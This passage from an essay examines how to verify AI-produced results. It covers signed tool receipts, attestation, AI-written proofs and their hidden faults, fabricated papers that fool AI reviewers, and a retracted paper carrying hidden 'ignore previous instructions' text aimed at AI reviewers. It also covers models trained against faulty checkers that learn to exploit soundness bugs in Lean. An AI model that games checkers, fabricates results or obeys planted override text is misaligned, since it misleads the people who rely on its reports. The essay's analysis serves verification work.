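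Anyone receiving an agent's results needs a trustworthy record of what the agent ran to detect invented results, and a link from each number to its run to detect misplaced ones. Neither is enough to detect a faulty experiment, because a program with a bug can produce a wrong number that is recorded accurately.

### Records that the model does not write

The obvious remedy is to have something other than the model write the record, and then to protect it. The table lists what each kind of record proves if it works as intended.

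| Record | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output logged by the instrument or tool | The tool gave this output for this input | The input, the tool, or the model's description of the output |
| Digital signature | Somebody with the signing key signed exactly these data | The data may be mistaken or invented |
| Trusted timestamp | The data existed by a certain time | They may have been false from the start |
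| Hardware attestation | A particular program was loaded on genuine secure hardware | The program may have a fault or false inputs |
| Independent collection | Two separate sets of data agree | Both may share an error, or a forger may have guessed well |

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the model can only request a tool, such as an email search. Separate software runs the tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short string calculated from a file so that, in practice, nobody can find a different file with the same hash. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a search that never took place.

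The model can still misread what the search returned. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which studies similar records, reports separately whether a record is intact and whether it supports the claim. In the email system, the same secret key makes and checks the signatures, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one. This is acceptable for a company that audits its own agent, but an outsider has to trust the company.

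A digital signature removes this difficulty by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a signature can be valid even when the signed data is wrong, for example when a laboratory signs a reading from a broken thermometer.

To get a trusted timestamp, the owner of a file sends its hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. A laboratory that does this before analysing its data can later show that it didn't alter them to suit the result. A forger can timestamp invented data just as easily, or timestamp a hundred versions and later present whichever one he prefers.

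In hardware attestation, a processor runs a program in a sealed area and signs a statement identifying the program. To link a result to that program, the receiver must also check that the signed statement includes the result's hash. Otherwise someone could attach a genuine attestation to invented output.

AI systems don't always respond consistently to attestations. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models negotiate the sale of an invention and measured how much they revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1. All ten revealed less when a tool reported that the attestation had failed. When it reported a pass, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o revealed much less than before. The attestations were simulated, and the tool returned only "true" or "false". Anyone can fake a bare "true", so a model that ignored it was not necessarily wrong.

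Collecting new data independently tests a study's finding rather than its original record. The 2010 trial found no such difference between the operations, and a second team that repeated the imaginary cornea trial with real patients would probably have found none either. Agreement is less informative if the first result was easy to guess, because a forger who invents the result everyone expects will often be right even though his data are false.

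### How signatures and attestations have failed

Attackers rarely need to break the mathematics of a signature, because getting the key is easier. Thieves have stolen software companies' signing keys and used them to sign malicious programs, which computers accepted as genuine. Some attackers have obtained false certificates, which identify the owner of a key, from the organisations that issue them. Programmers have also reused a secret number that should have been new for each signature, which lets anyone with two such signatures calculate the private key.

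Researchers have repeatedly extracted attestation keys from processors meant to protect them, by measuring side effects of the processor's calculations or by attaching equipment to the memory. Anyone who has such a key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran in the sealed area.

Forgeries made with a stolen signing key pass verification every time, like false proofs that exploit an unfixed bug in a proof checker. The owner can revoke the key after discovering the theft, but the thief can backdate his signatures. If a trusted timestamp shows that a signature existed before the theft, the thief can't have made it.

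None of this protects against deception before the measurement. For example, signed readings would not have exposed the carmakers' defeat devices in emissions tests, because the readings could be accurate.

### A claim of 92% accuracy

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to train a program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The agent reports that the program was right on 92% of 1,000 test images.

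If the hospital has only this claim, it has no hard evidence, because the agent could have written the same sentence if the program were right half the time or didn't exist.

The agent then supplies a log with the program's answer and the correct answer for each image, and the two match on 920 of the 1,000 lines. The hospital can now check the arithmetic. An accuracy of 92.37%, for instance, would be impossible with 1,000 images. This check catches slips and careless inventions, but the log still proves nothing about the program, because an agent that can invent one number can also invent 1,000 consistent lines.

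Next, the hospital gets a log from the service that ran the program. The service has signed the hashes of the program, the images and the output. If the signing key is safe, this program produced this output from these files. The hospital can compare the hash of the images with that of its own collection to check that the agent didn't substitute other images. It can also read the program to see whether it examines the images or just prints prepared answers.

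Even with the signed log, the result may be misleading. The agent may have trained the program on the test images, or it may have tried many programs and reported the best. If 50 programs each have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, the highest score on 1,000 images will be about 92%. A service that numbers its runs would let the hospital ask about the other 49 programs.

Finally, the hospital itself runs the program on 500 X-rays that the agent has never seen, drawn at random from the hospital's patients. The program gets 455 right, or 91%. If its true accuracy were only 80%, the chance of a score this high would be less than one in a billion. The result fits a true accuracy from about 88% to 93%, so it supports the claim without confirming the exact figure. Because a good program can come with a false record, the result would support the claim even if the agent had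 invented its first log.

The hospital must still know the correct answers for the new images, and the result may not hold for another hospital's patients. The hospital should also check what share of its X-rays are normal, because if about 92% are, a program that always answers "normal" would also pass the rerun.

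## Convincing arguments that are false

Most mathematics, and nearly all argument outside it, is written in ordinary prose. No program can check such an argument mechanically, and there is no measurement to repeat. A language model can write one for a false conclusion as well as for a true one, so the text alone is not evidence that the conclusion is true. It becomes evidence when someone who would probably notice a fault reads it and finds none. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such readers miss faults.

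### Where a false proof hides its fault

Here is a proof that the square root of 1,764 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it:

1. Suppose √1764 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor above 1.
2. Squaring gives a² = 1764b², so 1764 divides a².
3. Therefore 1764 divides a.
4. Write a = 1764c. Then b² = 1764c², so 1764 divides b² and, as in step 3, it divides b.
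5. So a and b have the common factor 1764, which contradicts step 1. No such fraction exists.

The conclusion is false, because 42 × 42 = 1764. Step 3 fails because 1764 divides 42² but doesn't divide 42. With 2 in place of 1764, this is the usual proof that √2 is irrational. That proof is correct because 2, unlike 1764, is prime, and a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied.

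A writer could disguise step 3 in several ways. They could write "Clearly, 1764 divides a", presenting an unproved step as obvious. They could write "By Euclid's lemma, 1764 divides a", citing a real theorem that doesn't apply, since the lemma is about primes and 1764 is not prime. A more deceptive version is "a² has the same factors as a, and 1764 is a factor of a², so it is a factor of a." The first clause is true if "factor" means prime factor, but the rest of the argument uses the word to mean any divisor.

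Anyone who knows that 1764 is a square will immediately reject the proof that its square root is irrational, but everyone else has to find the bad step. With 12 in place of 1764, the proof has the same fault (12 divides 6² but not 6), yet its conclusion is true because √12 is irrational. A reader who judges proofs by whether the conclusion sounds right would approve this one. Finding a fault in a proof also doesn't show that the theorem is false.

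### Expert referees and AI-written proofs

School competitions were an early test of AI-written proofs, and in 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But competition problems have known answers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that research questions are harder and slower to verify.

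The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first round in February 2026. Its report, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one proof OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

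The second round had formal grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI systems' attempts at ten new problems that other models had failed to solve in preliminary tests. The systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages, and two or three specialists refereed each one without knowing which system had written it. The editors then rated five solutions essentially flawless, 12 in need of minor revisions and three in need of major revisions, and rejected the other 19.

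Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. Three of the four systems relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and 16 of their 29 solutions passed. The fourth used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had technical problems during the run, and one of its ten solutions passed.

At least five of the 22 unsuccessful solutions admitted that they were incomplete, which is useful honesty. Many of the others presented themselves as finished proofs, and their faults resembled the disguises above:

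- A solution in geometry quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem.
- Another relied on an invented definition of the problem's central concept, and cited a paper that predates the real one.
- A third had a vague paragraph where the crucial step should have been, claiming that it followed from standard arguments.
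- A solution in probability cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. The difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to isolate this error.

Referees repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions contained meticulous detail on routine steps but little on the hardest ones. A reader who spot-checks a few steps will therefore mostly see sound ones and be reassured.

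Style was also a poor guide to correctness. The solution that appealed to standard arguments was generally lucid, while one referee found a flawless solution to another problem quite difficult to check line by line. Bad citations weren't a reliable sign of a wrong proof either, since three correct solutions to one problem closely followed a published paper without properly crediting it.

These results show how often the systems failed on problems chosen to be hard for AI. Nobody had planted errors for the referees to find, so the results don't measure how often referees miss them. If all the referees of a solution missed the same fault, that solution counts among the 17.

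### Papers written to fool AI reviewers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about AI research that nobody had carried out, with invented results and charts. They also told it to make each paper more convincing in a specified way, such as exaggerating the gains, choosing flattering comparisons, or hiding a gap in a proof.

Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers without any human reviewers. They saw only the manuscripts and couldn't run code or search the literature. Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to set a pass mark at which the panel would accept about 32% of papers, roughly the same share as a leading machine learning conference.

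At that mark, the panel accepted 67% of the papers with exaggerated gains and 35% of those with a hidden gap in a proof. The study's headline figure of 82% is for exaggerated gains with a slightly lower pass mark. The 35% is less dramatic but no more comforting. A panel that accepts fabricated papers about as often as real ones gives a reader no reason to believe the papers it accepts. (Because the proof-gap papers also had invented results, the 35% doesn't isolate how well the models check proofs.)

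The reviewers often raised integrity concerns about a paper but still scored it high enough for acceptance. o3 raised such concerns about 26% of the proof-gap papers and gave 41% of those an acceptance-level score.

Jiang and colleagues also asked the models whether each of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers contained fabricated or unsupported material, either as part of a review or as the only task. The likelihood ratio in the table, calculated from the study's rates, is for a paper that the model did not flag.

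| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Likelihood ratio if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, with review | 82% | 45% | 3.0 |
| o3, detection only | 98% | 84% | 8 |
| o4-mini, with review | 0% | 8% | 0.9 |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64% | 74% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1, with review | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24% | 12% | 1.2 |

Only o3 helped. Its ratio of 8 depends on a single missed fabrication, and an editor who relied on o3 would have to investigate 84% of the honest authors. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Reviewers would probably also do better if they could see more than the manuscript, as AI reviewers did when they could inspect the files behind Claude Code's papers.

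An author can also try to instruct the reviewing model directly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published biomechanics paper that contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and write a favourable review. The text was hidden in tiny print the same colour as the graph around it. The publisher has retracted the paper. Jiang and colleagues excluded such tricks from their experiment, so their acceptance rates are for papers that relied on ordinary persuasion.

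### Fabricated evidence and persuasion

Arguments outside scientific papers can also rest on evidence a reader can't inspect. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles. One copy of the model then invented supporting evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the text to remove those conflicts.

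Other models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave the subtlest false claims an average of 1.94 with no evidence and 3.91 after seeing evidence that had gone through three rounds of rewriting. Evidence made by an earlier method had left its average at 1.72, so the quality of the fabrication mattered a great deal. Across models, belief scores rose by an average of 93%.

The change also led the models to replace a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one in 29% of cases. People might not have done much better, since domain experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, although Wan and colleagues did not ask them about the claims.

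The models may not have reasoned badly. Someone who reads several expert statements supporting a claim, and can't look any of them up, should believe the claim more if such statements are usually genuine. But it is a mistake to keep assuming they are genuine when any language model can write them.

Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by using another model to predict the purpose of the evidence and generate a warning. The warning helps only if it lowers belief in fabricated evidence more than in genuine evidence, because a reader who becomes equally suspicious of both is no better at telling them apart.

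Persuasion studies measure whether people change their minds or behaviour, not whether the argument was false. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But an effective appeal for a good charity can be entirely accurate.

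Persuasion can even correct false beliefs. A 2024 article in *Science* found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%. (The journal has since issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the data, Retraction Watch reports, though the article's authors say that a reanalysis supports the finding.)

Measuring how much evidence a persuasive argument provides would require randomly assigning the same AI system true and false conclusions to argue for, then comparing how often it convinced people of each. If the rates were equal, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and being convinced would be no evidence that a conclusion was true. A more persuasive system could convince people more often of both true and false conclusions without changing the ratio.

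### OpenAI's manuscripts without formal proofs

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October catalogue have a formal proof, and the rest depend on prose. The share that depends on prose may be higher when counted by manuscript. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) put the number of machine-verified papers at 162 of 722 (22%). The two percentages are presumably based on different counts.

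Infobae reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished articles. The company also warned that the results had reached different stages of verification and that some of those without formal proofs might contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification.

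The best-documented error is the wrong sign behind the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew. Fakti.bg relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he suspects people will find more errors.

Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but the error rate could be higher because the number of withdrawals depends on how many manuscripts anyone has read closely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other mathematicians better than he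 was used to.

International Business Times Australia reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. The manuscript lacks a formal proof, and no outside expert appears to have published a full confirmation of it.

Readers also need to know how many problems the model attempted, because OpenAI chose what to publish from its answers to roughly 4,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 300 of them and that screening let through 2% of its wrong answers to the other 3,700. The catalogue would then contain 300 correct results and 74 false ones, so about 20% would be false. If the model had attempted only 700 problems and solved the same 300, the same screening would let through eight false results, less than 3% of the catalogue.

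OpenAI published statistics on the number of problems attempted. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems themselves, which the company says number in the thousands.

### What expert reading can still do

Unlike a bare assertion, a written proof shows its steps. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the conclusion must be true, however skilled the writer is at deception. A reader who has carefully checked every step therefore has something close to hard evidence, with a false-pass rate equal to the reader's own error rate.

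Mathematicians have relied on one another to check proofs for centuries. DeMillo and Lipton, who made the case with Alan Perlis in 1979, describe proof as a social process in which people come to believe a theorem after others have read, criticised, generalised and used it. Each use is another chance to find a fault. The process can be slow. Leonhard Euler's formula says that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and DeMillo and Lipton note that mathematicians needed another hundred years to define exactly which solids the formula covers.

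First Proof shows expert reading under very favorable conditions. The referees were specialists who could ask colleagues about the mathematics, and the solutions were short. All three reviewers of the geometry solution spotted its invented theorem. Someone had also already solved the problems, an advantage that readers of the October catalogue lack, so the referees could easily see that a solution was wrong when it set out to prove the opposite of the known answer.

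Several referees are much better than one if they make independent mistakes. If each has a 20% chance of missing a fatal error, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But when a proof cites a theorem from a respected paper and none of the referees looks it up, three are no better than one.

Checking these arguments takes a lot of work. About 30 referees met for two days to judge 39 solutions, or roughly a day and a half of expert time for each. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days from people who know the relevant subfields. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten First Proof solutions for $117. The cost of producing arguments has fallen far below the cost of reading them. DeMillo and Lipton say it has fallen to exactly zero, which isn't quite true, since another system in the same test cost about $480 per problem.

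When experts can't read everything, they have to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as clear prose, a familiar name or a long list of references. In First Proof, neither clear writing nor proper citation reliably distinguished the right solutions from the wrong ones. An increase in the number of manuscripts can therefore weaken the evidence from expert review, even if the experts are just as competent and the share of false manuscripts stays the same.

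DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof nobody can understand is useless even if it is correct. That may be true for someone who hopes to learn a method from it, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds doesn't have to understand the proof. DeMillo and Lipton also suggest, more persuasively, that OpenAI choose one important theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor. An audience can't verify a long proof during a talk, but it can ask about the step that the author hurried over, and a company that repeatedly had no answer would damage its reputation. According to Infobae, Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with formal proofs first.

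## How better generation changes what can be trusted

AI systems are getting better at both producing false evidence and detecting it. The table compares these two abilities for each kind of output. As before, "forger" includes any system that produces false items, even if no one intended to deceive.

| Output | What a forger must now do | What the receiver must do | Which is getting cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
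| Formal proof | Exploit an unrepaired fault in every checker used, or prove a statement that differs from the claim | Run current versions of several checkers and read the statement | Both, but reading an unfamiliar statement still takes an expert's time |
| Passing test | Write code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere | Hide the tests, isolate the grader and add new kinds of test | Mostly forging: a newer model got wrong code past the tests on far more tasks than an older one |
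| Citation | Find a real work that seems to support the claim | Look the work up, then read it | Checking that the work exists, but not so much checking that it supports the claim |
| Data | Generate records without the usual signs of invention | Get signed logs, rerun the analysis or collect new data | Forging: signed logs are cheap for computations, but new measurements aren't |
| Argument | Hide the fault in a difficult step | Have specialists read every step, or formalise the argument | Forging, by a wide margin |

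A receiver with automatic checks can keep up with a very large number of forgeries, but falls behind when somebody has to read or measure something for each one.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers bid for them. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to its job. Employers were willing to pay substantially more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models made these easy to write, but not afterwards.

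To estimate how this affected hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market in which workers put effort into applications that give employers some information about their ability. They then simulated the same market with applications that carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These two figures depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the fall in what employers would pay for tailoring comes from the platform's data.

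The result resembles the example in which every seller can present the top certificate, which hurts the best sellers and helps the worst. But nobody on Freelancer.com had to lie for this to happen. A tailored application was evidence that someone had read the job post and put effort into a reply, until a program could do both. A carefully written mathematical manuscript used to be similar evidence of effort.

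### What automatic lookup leaves behind

Automatic lookup makes it harder to publish an invented reference, but it is less effective at catching citations to real works that don't support the claim.

Invented cases and false quotations accounted for about three quarters of the legal errors that LawDistrict sorted. If lookups and text searches removed all of them, the drop would look like great progress, but every remaining error would involve a filing that misrepresented a real case.

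Lookup also removes a warning sign. An editor who finds one invented reference has good reason to distrust the rest of the list. Suppose that 99% of careful authors and 60% of careless ones submit lists in which every work exists. Such a list has a likelihood ratio of 1.65 in favour of a careful author. If software corrects everybody's list before submission, the figure for careless authors also rises to 99% and the ratio falls to 1. The lists are more accurate, but an editor can no longer use them to identify authors who don't read their sources.

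### Claims that move from argument to checked proof

Faster formalisation helps the receiver because it replaces an argument that somebody must read with a proof that a program can check. The time required fell very quickly in 2026. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes a June post by Tao, a leading mathematician who sets Lean tasks for a project on estimates in number theory. Volunteers who knew both the subject and Lean had been taking weeks to claim and finish a task, but AI systems were now completing almost every task within hours.

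Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help, and that a few months later an AI system formalised the theorem in 11 days. According to noze, OpenAI put the total computing cost of its ten August results, each with a Lean certificate, at about $2,000.

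Some mathematicians now treat a Lean proof as a condition of publishing. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, working with Levent Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, announced three results with Lean proofs in September but held back another because Lean hadn't finished verifying it. De Moura says that when strangers write to Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check the proof in Lean first.

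A missing formal proof is still only weak evidence against a result, because formalisation takes a lot of work where Lean's library lacks the definitions, and more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October catalogue had no formal proof. If formalising a correct proof became easy in every field, a missing one would be suspicious, just as Grossman's buyer assumes that an unlabelled box is empty.

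AI could change software more than it changes mathematics. De Moura recalls that proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it made sense only in critical areas such as cryptography. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that study a program, write a specification for it and prove theorems about it, with almost no human labour. On three real projects, the agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

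The number of theorems is hard to interpret because the agents wrote the specifications as well as the proofs. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. The autopilot bugs are more convincing because the programmers can confirm a bug by looking at what the program does. Easier formalisation therefore removes hidden gaps in an argument but makes the choice of statement more important, and outsiders find that choice harder to judge in software than for a famous conjecture.

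### Training against a checker

Training a model against a faulty checker rewards whatever exploits the fault, as in the DeepSeek case.

A simplified calculation shows how fast exploits can spread. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 5% of the time, and an exploit always works. At the start, one attempt in 100,000 uses the exploit. After each round of training, the model makes each kind of attempt in proportion to its number of successes in that round, so the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows by a factor of 20. After three rounds, there is about one exploit for every 12 honest attempts. After four, exploits make up more than 60% of all attempts.

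If honest attempts always succeeded, the exploit would have no advantage and its share would stay at one in 100,000. But if the statement were false or unprovable, only exploits could earn a reward, so training on faulty formal statements teaches a model to look for bugs. The same reasoning fits Thaman's finding that all 13 models took more shortcuts on harder tasks.

Developers can remove the reward for exploiting a fault in the checker by repairing the fault, if they notice it. They can also add a reviewer who looks for suspicious proofs, but if the model loses its reward only when the reviewer catches an exploit, training starts to favour exploits that the reviewer misses. A slower, stricter checker is less prone to this problem, but it makes training more expensive and may have faults of its own.

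### De Moura's case that attacks strengthen checkers

A developer can also deliberately use this kind of search to find faults in a checker and report them. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, "AI adversarial testing" found the three faults that Selsam reported.

De Moura expects the attacks to continue. According to Brossard, he said after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". But he thinks the attacks will make the checkers stronger. A small kernel can contain only so many faults, and every exploit discovered leads to a repair. Independent kernels seldom share a fault, so a forger usually needs a different fault in each. The postmortem that skybrian quotes concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs.

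Suppose that at any given time a forger has a 10% chance of knowing an unrepaired fault in a particular kernel. If the chances are independent, he has a 1% chance of knowing a fault in each of two kernels, and a 0.1% chance of knowing one in each of three. According to Lean's notes on the Collatz bug, he can put several exploits into a single proof. A forgery can therefore still get past kernels whose faults are unrelated, but only if he knows a fault in each one.

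Much of what happened in 2026 supports de Moura. Developers repaired the reported faults within days. They also looked for weaknesses nobody had exploited. Of the twelve kernel changes listed in the release notes for Lean 4.33.0, seven were precautions or dealt with problems not known to be exploitable. Since version 4.34.0, the kernel also checks some rules that it generates itself. Several people have built their own checkers, and de Moura says the Navier–Stokes proof, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, passed those too.

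The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the kernels' errors are independent. Nanoda's author had made the same mistake as Lean's developers, so Nanoda accepted one of the forged proofs in August. If several programmers find the same part of the logic confusing, a fourth or fifth kernel adds less protection than calculated.

Small checkers can also have many bugs. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system if an automatic analysis finds them safe. When the analysis is inconclusive, an experimental system called BCF lets the user supply a proof of safety, which a checker of about 5,000 lines verifies. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in that checker. For some proof steps, for example, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. Cai and colleagues showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted.

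They then wrote a replacement, also called Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the safety condition really holds. It rejects the forged proofs, and in their tests it accepted every genuine proof that the old checker accepted, plus 16 that the old one had wrongly rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast. De Moura would hope for this outcome, since looking for faults led to a better checker. Users of Keel still have to trust Lean, the compiler and the part of Linux that formulates each safety condition.

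De Moura's argument also depends on who finds the faults. The people who found faults in Lean in 2026 published them or told the developers. A forger who wanted to pass off unsafe software as verified would keep the fault he found secret, so its discovery would not make Lean stronger. Reporting could also have been easier for friendly researchers, since Brossard complained in August that the Lean project had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

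The forecast would look wrong if people searched just as hard and kept finding new faults at the 2026 rate for several years while the kernel's code barely changed. It would also be wrong if most new faults affected several kernels. A fall in the number of reports would support the forecast only if people were still searching as hard.

### Whether volume defeats auditing

DeMillo and Lipton, by contrast, argue that AI has made logical arguments effortless to produce while human attention is as limited as ever, so people will miss most flaws in the many machine-written proofs. They also worry about a false theorem entering the shared libraries that formal proofs build on. Such a theorem would let anyone prove anything, and it would do more damage the more results depend on the library.

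For arguments in prose, they are largely right, given how much expert time the First Proof solutions needed.

The case against trusting formal proofs is weaker, because a computer does most of the checking. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization said that it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. The checker was able to process a proof of that length, although it could still have a fault.

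Reading the statements takes longer, and the dispute is about how much longer. DeMillo and Lipton write that mathematicians have to spend days on the definitions before they know whether the AI understood the question. Buzzard's review in July took less than five minutes because he already trusted the definitions. One person could read the main statements of the 162 machine-checked papers in OpenAI's October release in about two working days at five minutes each, but would need 324 working days at two days each. An author can bring the reading time closer to five minutes by using standard definitions, and a reader could reasonably refuse to look at a result that doesn't use them.

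The danger to shared libraries is narrower than DeMillo and Lipton suggest. A misformalised theorem is still true as a formal statement, so it can't be used to prove a contradiction, though it can mislead people who rely on its name or description. A false statement can enter the library only through an extra axiom, which would show up in a list of axioms, or a fault in the software. Rechecking the library after a repair doesn't help with faults nobody has found, so their fear is justified to that extent.

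DeMillo and Lipton say that Nanoda missed the false Collatz proof because it shared blind spots with Lean's kernel. The bugs in the two checkers were unrelated, but the explanation does apply to the August forgery that Nanoda accepted.

Specialists can estimate how common flaws are by checking a random sample of machine-checked results. If they check 100 and find nothing wrong, the share of flawed results is very probably below 3%, by the same arithmetic as for random tests, whether the collection holds 700 results or 700,000. Such an audit, which nobody appears to have done, would test the volume argument directly. DeMillo and Lipton would be wrong about formal proofs if nearly every sampled result held up in several current kernels and matched its author's claim, and right if many failed.

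Checking a random sample of theorems offers little protection against someone who plants a single false one where it will do the most harm. Auditors can start with the theorems that the most other work depends on, but a forger may expect that.

### A bet on a false Lean proof

Two specialists have bet $256 on whether experts would notice a false proof in time. One works in computer security and formal methods, and the other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. They made the bet in 2026, and it runs for a year. The security researcher wins if somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets three conditions:

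- It passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it and discuss it on the Lean users' forum, for instance because it claims to settle an important question.
- It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed.

The flaw may be a subtle error in the formal statement or an exploit of a bug in Lean, broadly understood. The loser donates the money to a charity the winner chooses.

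The security researcher argues that AI companies want to train models on subjects where a program can mark the answers, and that Lean is the most attractive of these. Models trained this way regularly learn to cheat, and he sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. He also points out that people are bad at spotting malicious code, and that attackers have broken into computers by routes nobody had thought to defend, such as disturbing neighbouring cells in a memory chip.

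His opponent also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to cheat. But he thinks an exploit is fragile, because it has to look normal however an expert inspects it. The malformed definition in the false Collatz proof, for example, fails when somebody writes it out as ordinary source code. Lean users could automate this test for every definition in a suspicious proof. They could also examine the proof safely in the plain form that comparator exports.

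He concedes that a small exploit would be much harder to find among 100 million lines of AI-written Lean. He also admits that he hasn't thought much about errors in the formal statement. These may be his opponent's best chance, since some faulty formal statements of known problems went uncorrected until a surprisingly easy proof revealed the error. An error would be harder to hide in a famous conjecture, because many people will compare the formal version with the original, but they may not agree quickly on whether the two match. Superinteressante reports that mathematicians are still arguing over whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof answers the original question.

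The bet is apparently still open. The false Collatz proof came before it, and it isn't clear that the proof would have counted. The bug report came three days after the proof was published, but the security researcher himself says that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. The Riemann proof is the sort of result the bettors had in mind. If it passes comparator and somebody later finds a fatal error in it, the security researcher would have a strong claim to the money, but no such error has come to light.

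A single proof that met the conditions would show the Lean programmer was wrong. It is harder to say what would show the security researcher was wrong, because the bet counts only flaws that somebody discovers. The Lean programmer would win even if a false proof fooled everyone until the year was over.
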